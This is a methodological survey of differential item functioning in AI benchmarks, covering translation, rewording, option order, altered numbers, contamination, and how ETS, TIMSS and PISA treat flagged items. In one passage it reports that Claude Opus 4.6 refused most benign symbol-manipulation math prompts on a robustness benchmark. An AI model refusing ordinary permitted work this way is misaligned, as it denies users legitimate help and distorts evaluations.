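In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues published a large study of this kind on two translated benchmarks. They used MGSM, which has 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language, using their pool of just over 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

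To put the languages on one scale, they ranked the items by difficulty in each language and took as anchors the quarter of items whose ranks varied least. They then tested each remaining item for a shift in difficulty relative to English, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
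| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift (logits) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest rate on MGSM, at 63%. On Global MMLU, where the study did not include Telugu, Swahili reached 69% with an average shift of 2.67 logits, while Spanish had the lowest rate, 21%. Without Swahili, the average on Global MMLU would be about 24%.

Global MMLU had larger shifts but fewer significant ones, which suggests its estimates are noisier. The averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random error alone would make them positive.

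Difficulty rankings were more consistent for STEM and medical items than for other subjects. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.65 for STEM and medical items and 0.56 for the rest. But STEM also had the highest share of items with DIF (45.1%), and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%). Items that differ widely in difficulty can each shift considerably without changing places in the ranking, so the more consistent rankings do not show that science questions have less DIF after translation.

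### How far to trust the translation results

The selection of anchors is a weak point. An item that is among the easiest or hardest in every language can change rank in only one direction, so the stable quarter probably contains many such items. The difficulty of these items is also the hardest to estimate, because nearly all models get the same result on them. The significance test does not account for the uncertainty in choosing the anchors.

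The percentages also leave out the anchors. On MGSM, 63 items served as anchors and 187 were tested, so if no anchor had DIF, the share of items with DIF across the whole benchmark would be 36% instead of 48%.

Using the same models in both languages reduces the error in the comparison, because a model's peculiarity on an item cancels out if it appears in both. A formula that treats the two difficulty estimates as independent therefore overstates the error and makes the test too conservative. Including related models has the opposite effect and produces too many false positives. The study does not show which effect is larger.

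A more basic problem is that a model's ability may differ between the two languages. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching on ability is ill-defined when language itself affects performance. Their anchors allow for an overall drop, but not for one that changes the spacing between items. For example, two multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly 95% and 60% of the time in English differ by 2.5 logits. If the models understand no Swahili and guess, both success rates fall to 25% and the difference disappears. Relative to the average of the two, the easy question has become 1.3 logits harder and the hard one 1.3 logits easier, even if both translations are perfect. This may explain part of the very high rate for Swahili.

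Widespread DIF between languages does not necessarily change how models rank, because a δ that is the same for every model does not affect their order. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items by their estimated difficulty in one language and ranked new models on them in another. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. When they also used discrimination to choose the items, the Global MMLU correlation fell to 0.78. An item's discrimination in one language hardly predicted its discrimination in another (a correlation of about 0.10), although estimates from separate halves of the models within one language correlated at about 0.6. This suggests non-uniform DIF, which a test of difficulty alone cannot detect.

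### Faulty translations and faulty scoring

Some of the DIF on MGSM almost certainly comes from mistakes in the benchmark. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that one German translation asked how many girls were in the girl scouts where the English asked how many were not. Another turned "5 less" into "5 times less".

They also found faults in a widely used scoring program. French writers often put a dot where English has a comma, and the program read "2.000" as 2. An error of this kind affects only some items, so it looks like DIF. The effect on GPT-5 was large:

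| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions and scoring | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Better scoring only | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| Corrected questions only | 99.6% | 88.0% |
| Both | 99.6% | 98.4% |

With both corrections, the largest gap between any two languages was 1.6 points for GPT-5, 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better scoring alone raised Gemma 3 27B's Bengali result from 45.2% to 86.4%, because the model often wrote answers in Bengali numerals.

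The evidence on scoring is very strong because the models' answers stayed the same. The evidence on translation is somewhat weaker because of how Peter and colleagues corrected the questions. When most strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. If models still could not solve it, they repeated this step or reworded the English original. Revising questions until models can solve them will narrow a gap whatever its cause, even if the models really are weaker in that language.

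Smaller models still had sizeable gaps after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues tested models of about this size or smaller, so their results probably reflect both faulty items and real differences in language skill. They also used different scoring software, so the French error may not have affected their results.

### Rewording

Rewording a question in the same language avoids the problem of language skill, but the new version must still preserve the meaning. Early studies found that models are sensitive to wording and layout. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting alone could change accuracy by tens of percentage points.

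Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models on original and reworded versions of 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One language model wrote the rewordings, about 20 per problem on average, and a second discarded those that seemed to change the correct answer. Rewording sometimes made a right answer wrong and sometimes corrected a wrong one. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark from which MGSM takes its problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of problems in their original form, 38.2% in every form and 99.2% in at least one form.

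The 38.2% is a poor guide to performance on a typical rewording. If each of 20 rewordings independently made 5% of the correct answers wrong, 64% of those answers would be wrong at least once. The figure would fall further with 40 rewordings, even with the same model and problems. Thakur and colleagues also conclude that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more. Much of this difference follows from the models' starting scores, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

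Their comparison of types of rewording is more useful because it does not depend on counting the worst of many attempts. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when blank space was added. Mostly the same types did the most damage across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. In terms of the formula, most of the variation between types of rewording is a shift that all the models share.

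Some of Thakur and colleagues' rewordings may have changed the problem, which would be a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy than theirs, that the models rely on surface form instead of understanding. Some types of rewording removed content or added ambiguity, and no person checked whether the reworded problems still had the same answer. In one example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a string of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. If the rewording removed the numbers, that reply would be correct, and every good model would be marked wrong for giving it. When Thakur and colleagues used other language models to check the rewordings and mark the answers, the share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to about 35%.

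The instructions and answer symbols around a question can affect a model's answers more than the question's wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models that were playing one of five characters. They prepared five equivalent versions each of the character description, the task instruction, the statement to rate and the symbols for the answer options, and tested every combination. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols (from 1–5 to A–E, for example) shifted the answers more than rewording the statement did. For many statements, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of character. A researcher who changed the statement and the answer symbols at the same time could easily have attributed the effect to the wrong change.

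### The order of the answers

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question usually doesn't change its content. The main exceptions are questions with options such as "all of the above", which make little sense when listed first. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 41 questions in their MMLU sample whose correct answer was an option of this type, and in 37 of them it came last.

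They rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared once in every position. They then measured how often a model's choice changed in at least one rotation, and how unevenly its success was spread over the positions of the correct answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a changed choice | Unevenness across positions (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
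| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no overall preference for a position, yet its choice changed on more than a fifth of the questions when the options were reordered. These changes cancelled out in the average, so γ for each position in the formula would be close to zero. Asking Llama to reason before answering reduced the unevenness from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the share of changed choices stayed at about 53%.

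A model may switch from one wrong option to another, so a changed choice does not always change whether the answer is correct. Some choices may also change when a model sees the same order twice. Repeating the original order would show how much of the 22.5% comes from such changes.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) offers a likely reason why the two measures differ. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the rate of changed choices varies with the model's accuracy and uncertainty, while the overall imbalance varies with its preference for certain option letters. A model that is uncertain between two options can change its choice without preferring any letter.

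Large models now show much smaller position effects than early ones did. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that reordering the answer options could change accuracy by 13% to 75%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. When the prompt asked for the answer directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap was 8.1 points with that prompt and 1.5 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

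The problem can return in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-30B's was 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese. With about 1,400 questions per language, gaps as large as those in Chinese and Japanese are far too large to be chance. If a translated benchmark also changes the order of the options, evaluators could therefore confuse the effect of translation with the effect of option order. DeepSeek-V4's gap was no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages, and Li and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length was almost unaffected.

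High accuracy can also hide position effects. *Bits or permutations?* reports that a July 2026 study by Tamba tested four models on every possible order of the answer options and could detect a bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. When a model gets nearly every question right, a preference for one letter can change few of its answers, so a model that shows no bias on an easy benchmark may still show it on a hard one.

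### Changed numbers

Researchers can write variants of mathematics problems that have different answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and *GSM-Symbolic* interpreted this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

The original analysis compared the 50 scores on the variants with the score on the 100 original questions, which it treated as exact. But with a success rate of 80%, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and accounted for this uncertainty. Its statistical model, like the formula above, has a difficulty for each template and a version effect γ, but it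 leaves out δ and is fitted separately to each language model.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Larger numbers throughout the test would affect γ in the formula, and larger numbers in one template would affect its δ, even if the model had no memory of the original questions.

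The remaining causes seemed to differ between models. The drop disappeared when phi-2 wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model had trouble with calculation. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt and did not depend on the size of the numbers, so Długosz and colleagues suspect that learned patterns caused it.

With only 100 original questions, the study could easily miss a drop of 2 or 3 points, so the twelve models without a significant change may still have changed. The study undermines the sweeping conclusion about reasoning, but it cannot show that the smaller drops were due to chance.

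A fall in the average also doesn't show how many answers changed. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) pairs 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems with their originals and sorts the pairs by whether the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A method that newly fails 150 problems and newly solves 140 has the same net loss as one that newly fails 10 and newly solves none, but it is much less stable.

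Recent models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when a problem is altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's by 47%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. An analysis of right and wrong answers would find strong DIF against Claude because of these refusals, although they don't measure its skill in mathematics.

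*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores on GSM-Symbolic's main variants of 96.8% for GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives no scores on the original questions, so the figures do not show whether changing the numbers affected performance. The Claude Opus 4.6 score is also suspicious. The model scored higher, at 85.5%, on a harder set with an extra clause in each problem, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 98.8% of the English GSM8K problems that Peter and colleagues used. A fault in the prompt or the scoring is a more likely explanation than a weakness in arithmetic.

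### Variants that are meant to be harder

Any consistent drop in scores on a variant needs an explanation if the variant is supposed to be equivalent to the original question. If its makers deliberately made it harder, they intended a drop, and only an unequal drop among equally able models suggests DIF.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple variant, usually by changing the numbers, that can still be solved with the original method, and a hard variant that needs a different method. Both variants stay close to the original wording and have a new answer.

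Most of the 18 models scored only a few points lower on the simple variants than on the originals, but nearly all of them scored at least 10 points lower on the hard variants. GPT-4o scored 67.0% on the originals, 62.0% on the simple variants and 39.4% on the hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.5%, 58.4% and 38.7%. Both models' scores fell by similar amounts on the hard variants, so this comparison gives no sign that the hard variants favor either model.

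Huang and colleagues also read some of the wrong answers to the hard variants. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them give a presentation. The original task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, and the hard variant adds a condition about the order in which they speak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the new condition and gave the original answer, 1/12, instead of 1/36. Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to this kind of memorization, but they based each estimate on only 20 errors. The rest of the drop may reflect harder mathematics, so the full drop does not measure memorization alone.

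### Leaked questions

A model's training text may include benchmark questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorized an answer has an advantage on the original question but often not on a new variant. If only some models were trained on the question, the original has DIF in their favor.

To detect this, a researcher compares the change for models that may have seen the question with the change for models that cannot have, such as those trained before its publication:

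| | Original | Fresh variant |
|---|---|---|
| Models that may have seen it | 90% | 70% |
| Models that cannot have seen it | 70% | 68% |

The second group lost 2 points, which shows that the variant is only slightly harder. The first group lost 20 points, and exposure might explain the 18-point difference. On the log-odds scale, the losses are 0.09 for the second group and 1.35 for the first. Without the second group, a researcher could not tell whether the first group's score fell because the original had leaked or because the variant was harder.

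MATH comes close to providing such a comparison, because its problems are divided into a training part, which developers may use freely, and a test part. The simple variants in *MATH-Perturb* changed the scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Problems from the training part | Problems from the test part |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | −25.0 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9.8 | +1.7 |
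| GPT-4o | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| o1-mini | −0.6 | +2.6 |

MetaMath's results fit the pattern of memorization almost perfectly. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems and only 7.3% of their variants, but did no worse on variants of the test problems. Llama shows the same pattern more weakly. Gemini's score fell equally on both parts, so either the test problems had leaked too or the variants were harder for some other reason. The smaller differences are uncertain because only 115 of the problems came from the test part, so each one changes the score on that part by almost a full percentage point.

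A study without unexposed models or questions is much harder to interpret. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters did worse on paraphrased science questions, and suggested that memorization or dependence on surface form was the cause. One of the two models wrote the paraphrases, so errors in the paraphrases could also have caused the drop. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used the age of benchmarks as a rough guide to exposure. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better on the original wording than on paraphrases, as expected from leakage, but the correlation (−0.33) was not significant.

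Several things besides memorization can make the original question look easier for only some models. A variant that is 1 logit harder lowers a 98% chance of success to 95% but a 60% chance to 36%. The weaker model loses 24 percentage points and the stronger one loses 3, even though neither has memorized anything. This difference disappears when the losses are compared in log-odds. Refusals and scoring errors can also affect one family of models more than another. A developer may also have trained its models on similar problems in the benchmark's usual style, which makes the original more familiar even if the question itself never leaked.

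The choice of items can also create the pattern. If a researcher looks only at questions that a model answered correctly in the original, the model's success rate on the variants will be lower on average, because some of the original successes were luck. If a benchmark's makers kept only questions that certain older models failed, those models will do better on fresh variants, which could hide a leak or look like the reverse of one.

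Newly written tests avoid direct leaks, but their questions don't correspond to particular old ones. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did worse on the new set, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. If the two sets are equally hard, comparing them can estimate γ for the whole test, but without paired questions it cannot identify which items leaked.

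Equal success on both versions does not rule out a leak. A model that learned the method from a leaked solution may solve any problem that differs only in its numbers, and the leaked text may include translations or paraphrases of the question. Peter and colleagues note that the English questions in MGSM may have leaked more than their translations, which would widen the gap between languages.

Researchers can look for further evidence by removing the question and showing the model only the answer options. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that the severity of answer bias was strongly correlated with the degree of contamination, while the position of the options had relatively little effect. A model that picks the right option without the question may have memorized the item, or it may be choosing that option because it is longer or more precise than the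 rest. Running the same check on models trained before the benchmark appeared would help to distinguish these explanations.

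## Finding out why a question behaves differently

A DIF test can show that an item works differently for two groups, but not why. The item is faulty only if the cause is something the test is not meant to measure. On school tests, expert reviewers have often failed to find a cause, and many differences seem to come from topics that the test makers included on purpose. The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the suspected feature and give the item again, which is easier with language models than with people.

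### Benign and adverse DIF

Much of the work on causes starts from a theory that Shealy and Stout published in 1993, along with SIBTEST. A simple version adds a second ability, N, to the Rasch model:

logit P = θ + cN − b

Here c measures how strongly the item depends on N. Ackerman and Ma stress that this dependence alone does not cause DIF. A mathematics item with a long text depends on reading skill, but it has no DIF if equally good mathematicians in both groups read equally well.

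Equal group averages on N do not guarantee this. Suppose that, within each group, N rises by an average of 0.5 units for each unit of θ. Both groups average 0 on N, but group A averages 1 on θ and group B averages 0. At θ = 1, members of group A are at their group's average, so their average N is 0. Members of group B are one unit above their group's average, so their average N is 0.5. If c is 1, the item favors group B by 0.5 in log-odds.

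Roussos and Stout (1996) developed the theory further in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*. If the test's makers want the item to measure the second ability, the ability is called auxiliary and the DIF it causes is benign. Otherwise, the ability is a nuisance and the DIF is adverse. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) gives computer proficiency as an example of a nuisance.

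Some items on a mathematics benchmark might require a long chain of arithmetic. Suppose c is 0.5 and models in family A are 1 unit better at such chains than other models of the same overall ability. These items then favor family A by 0.5 in log-odds, or about 1.2 on the ETS scale, which is moderate DIF if statistically significant. The DIF is benign if the benchmark's makers want arithmetic to count.

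Suppose the answers to some other items are fractions, and the scoring program accepts "3/4" but not "0.75". When family B's models solve such an item, they write a decimal a fifth of the time. A family B model that solves the item 90% of the time gets credit only 72% of the time, and one that solves it 50% of the time gets credit 40% of the time. This DIF is adverse because the models did the mathematics correctly. It would be benign if the test measured instruction following and the prompt asked for a fraction.

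Family B's models cannot score above 80% on the fraction items, however able they are. When strong models score well below 100% on an easy item, the researcher should check the scoring, although refusals can also cause such a ceiling.

### Rival explanations

A question can behave differently for reasons other than a second ability. In *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?*, Wu objects that researchers often assume a second ability without evidence that it exists, when many other hypotheses would explain the same result.

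Ackerman and Ma produced DIF by simulating two groups that had identical distributions of two abilities and differed only in how they solved problems. In the first group, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, while the second group needed both. For example, a test-taker 2 units above average in reasoning and 2 units below average in calculation might have a 50% chance of success in the first group and 10% in the second. Language models could differ in this way if some write a program to do the arithmetic and others have to calculate in text.

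An item's difficulty and discrimination can also be related to DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* found that, in field tests by the American testing organization ACT, DIF tended to favor females on easy items and males on hard ones. It more often favored White examinees on items with high discrimination and minority examinees on items with low discrimination. The matching may cause part of this pattern, because total scores do not match people exactly on ability when items differ in discrimination. A reviewer could then search an item's wording for the cause of a difference that the matching produced.

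### What reviewers find

Reviewers should do relatively well with translated tests, because they can compare the two versions line by line. In one of Hambleton's examples, an English question asks where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. In the Swedish version, "webbed feet" became "swimming feet", which gives away the answer, the sea.

*Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) examined verbal questions from Israel's Psychometric Entrance Test, which candidates took in the original Hebrew or in Russian translation. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 34% of the items for DIF. It flagged 65% of the analogies, mostly for favoring the Russian speakers, and 45% of the sentence completions. An analogy has only a few words and no context, so one word that is easier in translation may make the whole item much easier.

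A panel of translators then suggested reasons for the DIF in each item. The main ones were changes in word difficulty, item format and content, and differences in cultural relevance. These suggestions are sensible, but the panel was explaining differences already found by statistical analysis. Two versions of a question nearly always differ in some way, so a panel that looks for a reason will usually find one.

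Reviewers found much less in a Canadian study. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, compared English- and French-speaking sixth-graders on tests of mathematics and social studies. Translators translated the French items back into English, and three reviewers compared these versions with the originals. They found translation differences in only 2 of the 7 mathematics items with DIF and 6 of the 26 in social studies. Some of the other 25 items may have had faults that this method hides. For instance, someone translating the Swedish bird question back into natural English might well write "webbed feet" again.

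Ackerman and Ma end their article with four items from a national test and invite readers to guess which group each one favored. Three of the items had DIF, and Ackerman and Ma could suggest an explanation for only one, which favored males and involved knowledge of cars. Reviewers of AI benchmarks probably have a harder task, because few people know a model family's tendencies as well as teachers know, from experience, what confuses students.

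### Words that predict DIF

If the cause of DIF lies in an item's text, a computer might find patterns across thousands of items that a reviewer would miss. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for such patterns in 42,180 English and mathematics items from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model on about 80% of the items to predict from the text alone which group, if any, an item's DIF would favor. They then tested the model on items it had not seen and estimated how much each word contributed to its predictions.

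They did this for eight pairs of groups. The predictions accounted for 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys (an R² of 0.32), but only 4% between Native American and White students. The 4% is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because nearly all of the variation in the estimates for that pair may have been noise. On average, only 166 Native American students had answered each item, and the typical standard error of a DIF estimate (0.47) was larger than the spread of the estimates across items (0.40). For girls and boys, noise made up only about a quarter of the variation.

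Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with DIF in favor of girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with DIF in favor of boys. Many of the influential words for the other groups also came from particular school topics. "Quotient" and "equation" were associated with DIF in favor of Black students over White students, and "kilograms" and "clock" with DIF in favor of White students over Black students. Maeda and Lu conclude that most of the words seem to mark smaller topics that the test is designed to include, which would make the DIF benign. For example, if girls write better than boys with the same total score, the DIF will show up mainly on the writing items, which are a minority of the test.

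This conclusion may not hold for AI benchmarks. The writers of these school items followed guidelines for avoiding unfair content, so they had probably removed many adverse causes before any student saw the items. Few AI benchmarks go through a comparable review for features that would favor one model family.

The word lists are also only a rough guide. Some of the words, such as "a" and "two", have no obvious connection to DIF. When Maeda and Lu trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of estimated word contributions had a correlation of only 0.60. They also warn that deleting a word associated with DIF may not change the DIF. For example, the phrase "read the following story" might predict DIF because one group is better at reading stories, in which case the whole story is the cause.

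### Blind reviews and matched controls

If reviewers find a complicated diagram in 12 of 20 flagged items and in 60 of 100 unflagged items, the rate is 60% in both groups, so the counts give no reason to think the diagrams caused the flags. The chemistry experts who explained the chatbots' results had no such comparison.

In a blind review, the researcher mixes flagged and unflagged items and asks experts to predict which group each item favors, if any. This requires little more than the experts' time, and their success rate shows whether they can recognize the causes. If they do no better than chance, their explanations for single items deserve little trust, although there may still be a cause they cannot see.

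To help test a specific suspicion, a researcher can use matched controls, pairing each flagged item with an unflagged one from the same subject and counting how often the suspected feature occurs in each set, as Zheng and Yang did in their content audit. The two items in each pair should have similar difficulty and discrimination, because the ACT results show that these can be related to DIF whatever the item is about. Roussos and Stout also recommend testing items that draw on the same suspected ability as a bundle.

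Such comparisons show only that a feature and DIF occur together. Items with long calculations may also have longer texts and more often have fractions as answers. A researcher can match the items on text length, but other features will always remain unmatched.

The models' answers may provide better clues than the questions. If family B's rejected answers to the fraction items are correct but written as decimals, the researcher can fix the scoring program and rescore the stored answers. This changes only the suspected cause and requires no new runs, so a scoring problem is usually the easiest explanation to test.

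### Editing the item and testing again

*Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) distinguishes observational studies of existing items from randomized studies of specially constructed ones. *Exploration of Causes of Bias in Test Items* used constructed items to compare Black and White test-takers. The items came in pairs, with a suspected element present in one and missing or modified in the other. The study tested 16 specific hypotheses, most with only five or six items each, so an unusual item could strongly affect a result.

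The same design works for an existing item. Suppose two families of equally able models attempt three versions of it:

| Version | Family A | Family B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Suspected feature removed | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Unrelated detail changed | 80% | 61% | 19 points |

The subject, the models and nearly all of the text stay the same, so the edit is the only systematic difference between the first two rows. The third row shows that rewriting alone does not close the gap. Without that row, a researcher could mistake the effect of contamination for the effect of the suspected feature. Adding the feature to an item without DIF would be a further test.

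A person may remember one version when answering the next, so researchers usually have to give the versions to different people. They can give all three versions to the same language model in separate sessions, provided that it does not store information between sessions.

Studies of human test-takers show that revising a question can reduce its DIF. In *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, Curley and Schmitt (1993) rewrote 7 sentence completions and 16 analogies with extreme DIF and gave them again. The changes appeared to reduce the DIF, and its source was often the particular words in an item rather than the reasoning it required. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a follow-up to the Israeli study, covers 37 items that a panel revised to remove the suspected causes of DIF. DIF fell in 27 of them, significantly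 in 12, and rose in 8, significantly in 2.

Some improvement would be likely even without editing, because researchers choose items whose estimated DIF is large, and some of those estimates are too large by chance. Suppose the true values of Δ have a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Items with an estimated Δ of −2 will then average about −1 in a second test, even without any edits. Researchers have to retest the original alongside the revised version to separate this effect from the effect of the edit.

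An edit that removes DIF does not show whether the DIF was benign. Splitting the long calculations into short ones might remove the DIF from the arithmetic items, just as better scoring would remove it from the fraction items. But the short calculations would no longer measure a skill that the benchmark's makers wanted to include.

Editing also takes the most work of any method. Someone has to write each version and check that it has the right answer and changes nothing else important. Each version also needs many runs, because results vary by chance. Suppose each family in the table has ten models, and every model has its family's chance of success on each run. With five runs per version, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so a fall from 20 points to 2 would not be statistically significant. With 50 runs, the standard error is about 4 points and the fall is clearly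 significant, but the three versions of this item then require 3,000 answers. That is practical for a short multiple-choice question, but rarely for a programming task that takes an AI agent several hours. A developer may also have withdrawn some of the models in the original response matrix, in which case nobody outside the company can test them on the edited item.

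## When to drop, repair, keep or report a question

A DIF flag alone is not enough to decide what to do with an item. Programs that test people have dealt with flagged items for decades, and they normally look for a cause before removing one. Makers of AI benchmarks could adopt much of this practice by repairing or dropping items with known defects, keeping items whose DIF has a legitimate or unknown cause, and publishing scores with and without the flagged items.

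### How ETS uses its three categories

ETS classifies test items as category A, B or C, for negligible, moderate or large DIF. According to Zieky, its writers avoid topics that have often produced category C items, such as military matters, unless the subject requires them. Test assemblers choose from category A first. If it has too few suitable items, they turn to category B, preferring those with the smallest DIF. They may use a category C item only if an important part of the test plan requires it and they judge that bias did not cause the DIF. They must also record why they needed the item, and an independent reviewer must agree.

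Meeting the test plan takes priority over keeping DIF low. Assemblers are also not allowed to use up the category A items on the first few editions of a test, because later editions would then have more and more DIF.

If too few people have answered an item for a DIF analysis before it appears in a live examination, ETS runs the analysis after the examination but before it reports any scores. People who did not work on the test, including some from outside ETS, then review every category C item. If they judge an item possibly unfair, ETS must remove it from the score. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair on a test of general knowledge.

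Before a test is given, an assembler can skip a flagged item without knowing why it has DIF, because another item on the same topic can replace it. After the test there is no substitute, so someone has to judge what caused the DIF. Makers of an AI benchmark could likewise write more items than they need and use DIF to choose among items on the same topic. Unlike the procedure in the Golden Rule settlement, this method would compare only test-takers of equal ability.

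### Items that misbehave in one country

TIMSS is an international study of mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades. Its analysts estimate each item's Rasch difficulty separately in every country, with the average difficulty set to zero so that a country's overall level doesn't affect the comparison (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*). They send an item to review if its difficulty in one country differs from the international average by more than 2 logits. This is a high threshold, since a difference of 2 logits lowers a 50% chance of success to 12%. On the ETS scale, it is a Δ of 4.7, about three times the minimum for category C.

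Reviewers then look for a cause in the translation records and archived copies of the digital test. If they find an error, they can delete the item for that country, or only for the students who took the test in the affected language. If the scoring rule needs improvement, they can keep the item and change its scoring, for example by turning a two-point item into a one-point item. Tyack and colleagues stress that the vast majority of the data enter the analysis without such changes.

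Some questions can be repaired without collecting new answers. In TIMSS 2003, a mathematics item had a printing error in Moldova's Russian version. According to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Country Adaptations to Items and Item Scoring*, the remedy was to recode every answer D as B and every B as D.

The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center also publishes its decisions in *Modifications to the TIMSS 2019 Achievement Data*, which lists every deleted item with a short reason. In the main tests, the center deleted 28 items for all countries in at least one format, computer or paper. It deleted 15 of them for "severe differential item functioning", 11 for poor discrimination, and two because a wrong option was too attractive. Among the deletions for a single country or language, 17 were for translation errors, four of them in Kazakh, and only two were for a severe interaction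 between item and country with no named cause. Most of the other deletions in single countries were for poor discrimination or unreliable scoring.

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its analysts usually keep an item that behaves differently in one country and estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for it there, which is a form of partial invariance. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure. The analysts first fit one set of item parameters to all groups, each of which is one language within one country. They then measure how far each group departs from the shared curve:

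RMSD = √Σ w(θ)[O(θ) − E(θ)]²

O is the group's observed success rate at ability θ, E is the rate that the shared curve predicts, and w is the share of the group's students at that ability. Suppose the group's students are split evenly among three ability levels, where the curve predicts success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the observed rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, the RMSD is 10 percentage points. If the observed rates are instead 40%, 50% and 60%, the average difference is zero, but the RMSD is still about 8 points, because squaring prevents positive and negative gaps from canceling.

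When an item's RMSD for a group is above a limit, the analysts give the group its own parameters for that item. They lower the limit in steps to keep as many items as possible common to all groups. An item with separate parameters no longer links the country to the others, but it still helps measure the country's students. The analysts drop a group's answers to an item only in the rare cases where separate parameters do not solve the problem.

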